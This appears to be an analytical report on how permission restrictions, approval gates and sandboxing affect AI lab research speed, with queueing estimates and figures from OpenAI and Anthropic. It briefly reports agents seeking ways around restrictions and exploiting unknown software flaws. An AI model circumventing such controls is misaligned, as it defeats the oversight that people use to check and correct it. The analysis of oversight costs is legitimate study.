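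A large laboratory could fairly easily run an experiment that assigns research tasks at random to agents with broad or narrow permissions, then compares how many tasks each group finishes and how often a person has to step in. If agents with broad permissions finish 46% of their tasks, the laboratory would need about 1,500 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 41%, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. Thousands of agents could work through that many in days. The experiment would reveal little about what the restrictions prevent, though, because serious damage is probably too rare to show up in 3,000 tasks.

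### Four kinds of cost

| Cost | Example from the learning-rate task | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for approval | The agent repairs the training script and waits for a review | Fewer gated requests, or more reviewers |
| Tasks that become impossible | The agent needs a second checkpoint that the policy does not let it read | A wider policy, or a person who does that step |
| Harmless actions blocked | A classifier mistakes tidying up the agent's own files for mass deletion | More accurate rules |
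| Staff time | Engineers write the policy and maintain the broker | Standard policies, and fewer exceptions |

Tasks that the restrictions make impossible are the hardest to count. Logs record waiting, but not the tasks that researchers stop assigning because they know agents cannot do them. If somebody does assign such a task, agents may look for a way around the restriction, as they did at OpenAI in May. Anthropic now asks the organisations that test its models' hacking ability to confirm beforehand that each challenge can be solved.

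A wrongly blocked action usually reduces productivity much less. Auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, or about two in every 500, and the agent can often find another method within minutes. It loses more time if it has to wait for a person to answer.

Isolation can also make a system less reliable, which adds to the staff time. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork inside a virtual machine, so users could not use Cowork at all if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside and left only code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help find the fault. The virtual machine also kept out the security software that business customers use to monitor their computers. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

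### How long an agent waits for a reviewer

Waiting is the easiest of the four costs to model. Take one reviewer who handles requests one at a time. If requests arrive at random, reviews vary randomly in length around a mean of *s*, and the reviewer is busy for a share *u* of the time, the mean time from request to decision is

*s* / (1 − *u*).

In a queue of this kind, the average number of requests waiting or under review is *u*/(1 − *u*), and new ones arrive at a rate of *u*/*s*. Dividing the number by the rate gives the formula. For six-minute reviews, which are an assumption, it produces these delays:

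| Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 minutes |
| 80% | 30 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour |
| 95% | 2 hours |

If a reviewer is idle for a fifth of the day, filling most of that time with work would quadruple the delay, though a manager might see the idle time as wasteful.

Now suppose that 1,000 agents each make two gated requests a day. At six minutes each, reviewing the 2,000 requests would take 200 hours, or 25 people working eight hours without a break. If the laboratory gated only a tenth of those requests, review would take 20 hours, and four people working eight-hour days would be busy about 63% of the time. With a separate queue for each reviewer, an agent would wait 16 minutes on average for a decision. A shared queue would cut this to about seven minutes, because no request would wait for a busy reviewer while another was free.

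These figures apply only if agents make requests while reviewers are at work. If requests arrive evenly around the clock and reviewers work a single eight-hour shift, two-thirds of requests arrive when nobody is there and wait an average of eight hours for the next shift. The average delay across all requests is then more than five hours. A laboratory with agents running overnight would therefore gain far more from reviewers in another time zone than from faster reviews.

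### Why parallel agents hide the wait

A researcher with several agents may hardly notice these delays, because the others keep working while one waits. By mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once and over 10% were running at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's figures. If each agent works for four hours between gated requests and then waits 30 minutes, it is idle 11% of the time, so nine such agents do as much work as eight that never wait. An idle agent generates no text, so the ninth adds little expense unless waiting agents hold GPUs that others could use.

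Adding agents stops increasing output once reviewers have no time for more requests. A reviewer who needs six minutes per request can approve at most ten an hour, and each approval lets an agent work for four more hours, so one reviewer can keep at most 40 agents busy. If a laboratory runs more than 40 agents per reviewer, the queue of requests grows but the agents do no more research in total.

Agent use may be growing fast enough to reach this limit with little warning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 reports that its median researcher's daily use, valued at the prices outside customers pay, rose 62% from September to October. If gated requests grew at that rate, a reviewer who was busy half the time would be busy 81% of the time a month later, and a decision would take 32 minutes instead of 12. After a second such month, requests would arrive faster than the reviewer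 could answer them.

Parallel work cannot make up for every delay. If a team needs the result of one run before it can choose the next ten, a delay to that run delays all the later ones.

### A bound on the total cost

Let *S* be the speed of research with agents, compared with research without them, and let *f* be the share of the agents' contribution that restrictions remove. The remaining speed is

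1 + (1 − *f*)(*S* − 1).

If agents make research 1.5 times as fast and restrictions remove a fifth of the gain, the speed falls to 1.4 times, a reduction of about 7%. If agents make research three times as fast, the same restrictions reduce the speed by about 13%. The reduction always stays below 20%, because the agents' contribution is only part of the total. These figures are also illustrations, since nobody has measured *f*, and they assume that the restrictions don't slow people's own work. A shutdown that stops researchers from running jobs themselves could slow research more.

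Estimates of *S* vary. In September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

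METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If AI accounts for 80% of a rise in speed from 1 to 1.9, then removing a fifth of AI's contribution lowers the speed to about 1.76, a loss of about 8%. AI's share could be smaller, though. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, restrictions on agents slow the company less.

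METR's estimate compares Anthropic with its own earlier pace, when staff already had some help from AI, so it is not quite the *S* of the formula. Anthropic was also restricting its agents throughout, so the estimate includes any resulting loss of productivity. It froze its training environments in April and paused some of them again in the summer, and its benchmark scores still rose faster than before. A laboratory can therefore speed up under substantial restrictions, though how much faster Anthropic would have gone without them is unknown.

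### What happened when code review fell behind

The best evidence on overloaded reviewers comes from an ordinary software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers measured how each developer's output changed after adopting AI tools and compared that with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

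Output per active developer roughly doubled. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46, after excluding changes that affected the whole company in a given month. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools. The company also had many new code repositories and no limits on AI spending, so it is probably a favourable case.

The study did not examine permissions, but code review is a kind of approval gate. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. In the simple queue, a reviewer who goes from 40% busy to 80% busy takes three times as long to reach a decision. In one comparison, He and colleagues found a much smaller slowdown. After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human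 review to merging than others by the same author in the same month.

The company avoided a longer queue partly by sending fewer changes to people. The share of changes reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share checked by an automated reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%. People also wrote less when they did review, and the share of changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The same may happen at an AI laboratory with an overloaded gate. Its records would then show tolerable delays but not that people were checking much less.

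It is unclear how much harm the thinner review did. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but note that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. These measures would also be less informative for training code, because developers tend to reverse changes that visibly break a product, and a flawed grader can run for weeks without breaking anything.

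Public code shows a similar pattern among people who run many agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI repositories belonging to 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, but for operators of agent fleets the rate fell below 30%. These operators were already getting less review than others in early 2024, before agents were in use, when their rate was about 50%. The review rate for AI-written changes in general was typically about eight percentage points lower than for other changes, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the changes by contributor.

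### What agents can finish without help

A permission gate reduces productivity most when it interrupts an agent that would otherwise have finished alone. OpenAI's November figures indicate how often that happens for different kinds of research work. The last column below is an inference about what each task needs.

| Task | Agents succeeded without human help | Main permission needed |
|---|---|---|
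| Monitoring training runs | 79% | Read logs and measurements |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | Read code and documents |
| Launching training runs | 35% | Submit jobs that load a checkpoint |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% | Write tasks and graders |
| Writing code for inference systems | 25% | Change the programs that serve models |

Agents did best at tasks that mostly require reading. A laboratory could therefore restrict writing and job submission tightly without losing much of the work that agents already do well. Agents fail or need help about two times in three when they launch a training run, so a person is often involved anyway. Requiring that person's approval should add less delay than it would if the agent were working alone.

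The figures could be misleading if restrictions caused some of the failures. OpenAI had tightened restrictions on its research clusters in July, and an agent that cannot reach a service it needs will fail however capable it is. Naam adjusted OpenAI's data for related problems, namely ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and errors in the agents' tools. Even with this adjustment, he estimates that the agents reach 80% success only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. His estimate for Google is about nine minutes. Both estimates suggest that ability often limits the agents more than permissions do, but neither isolates the effect of permissions.

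Success rates also rose in a year when OpenAI added many restrictions. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents finished alone went from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. The company warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they stopped assigning tasks that the new restrictions had made impossible, the success rate would go up while agents became less useful.

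*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which researchers gave two agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing, and six days. The papers' original authors rejected both results. Each agent stopped with more than half of its budget for model use unspent, and the researchers blamed poor judgement. These are only two cases, but a larger budget would have made little difference in them.

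OpenAI's researchers nonetheless value their agents highly. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would give up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the agents for three months and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Those answers are about losing agents altogether, so they set a rough ceiling on how much value permissions could remove. If restrictions removed a fifth of the agents' value, and the amount researchers would give up scaled in proportion, they would give up about 6% of their computing power to lift the restrictions. That is close to the 7% from the speed calculation, although both estimates rest on the same guess of a fifth, and people rarely have to act on their survey answers.

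### Staff and computing spent on controls

When Anthropic strengthened its security from April 2026, it redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers rotated out of pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers spent ten weeks each on this, the work took about 29 engineer-years, not counting the researchers.

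Only part of that effort was due to restricting agents. Anthropic was also defending itself against outside attackers and improving reliability, which it would have wanted to do anyway. Some of the work, such as making services verify each other's identity, should stay useful for years, whereas the time a reviewer spends on a request helps only with that request.

At OpenAI, recorded working time on safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September, as the company hired staff and existing researchers changed fields. Growth accelerated after the Hugging Face incident. The recorded time includes research into model behavior as well as work on controls, so it overstates the time spent on permissions by an unknown amount.

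Controls use computing power too. According to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, a Ukrainian news report, OpenAI has said that monitoring can use computing equal to about 20% of the inference it checks. A monitor has to keep reading what agents do while they work, whereas a permission check on a storage request takes almost no computing. If either would prevent the same harm, the permission probably costs less to run, though somebody has to keep it up to date.

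### What OpenAI's pauses did to its research

OpenAI has published the closest thing to a measurement of how restrictions affect training. It tightened restrictions on its research clusters in July, and it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, it confined one model, Astra, to higher-security environments after early evidence of dangerous hacking ability.

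In the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had received about a quarter of the combined allocation, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

GPUs redirected to other experiments are still in use, but those experiments may be less valuable. If the redirected computing was worth half as much to OpenAI as the Astra work it replaced, the loss would be about 9% of the value of all this computing, instead of 2%. OpenAI does not estimate the difference in value. The comparison also covers only one week and starts from an unusual baseline, because most Astra-class runs between 20 July and 6 August were tests of the new safety and security measures.

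Despite the restrictions, the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. This suggests that many researchers found other work to do. However, OpenAI's computing supply had grown, and the average leaves out anyone whose experiments had stopped completely.

### Speed against rivals

The 7% loss in the illustration comes to about 24 days a year. If one laboratory accepts that loss and its rivals do not, it falls further behind each year, and a company that expects AI to speed up its own development may fear that the gap will compound. Commercial pressure adds to this concern. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its findings, and it withheld details of what was driving its acceleration. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports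 that co-founder Sam McCandlish called these details commercially sensitive and said they could give others a roadmap for going faster. His reasons indicate how much the company values speed, but they are not evidence that permissions reduce it.

Anthropic addressed the point more directly in May, when it said that broad access had made its developers more productive. The company gave no figure and described no comparison, and its models had improved over the same 12 months. Staff impressions are also a poor guide to the speed of a whole company. Infobae reported that Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because employees put little effort into their answers and partly because one person's gain does not speed up the company by the same amount.

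Firm limits can also save time. Anthropic argues that people can supervise an agent less closely when its access is tightly restricted, and it offers a ready-made container in which Claude Code can run unattended, without approval for each action. Sandboxing cut Anthropic's permission prompts by 84%, which suggests that sandboxed agents are interrupted less often, but it is not known whether they complete more useful research as a result.

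Restrictions may also prevent stoppages. OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer and its 11-day halt after the DNS breach total 25 days, close to the yearly loss in the illustration. Comparing the two overstates the benefit of restrictions, because OpenAI kept most of its GPUs busy in August and never stopped all research. If the stoppages delayed research by a third of their length, or about eight days, then restrictions that delayed it by 24 days a year would not be worthwhile on speed alone. Restrictions that removed only a twentieth of the agents' gain would delay research by about six days, and would be worthwhile if they prevented both stoppages. Tighter permissions might have prevented neither, since the July agents used unknown software flaws and the September breach began with a network mistake.

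By this measure, removing permission to overwrite checkpoints or delete other people's jobs is much easier to justify than requiring human approval for every training job. A laboratory that counts only its own lost days will restrict its agents too little, because other organizations can be harmed too. Hugging Face, for example, had to respond to an attack that it did nothing to cause.

The argument from competition is strongest against restrictions that one laboratory adopts alone. If all laboratories had to accept similar limits, each would lose some speed, but none would fall behind as a result. Anthropic said in August that the world would benefit from a lawful, verifiable mechanism for coordinating the pace of development. Permissions would be hard to include in such a mechanism, because an outsider would need to see who and what can access a laboratory's most sensitive systems, which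 each laboratory has good security reasons to keep private.
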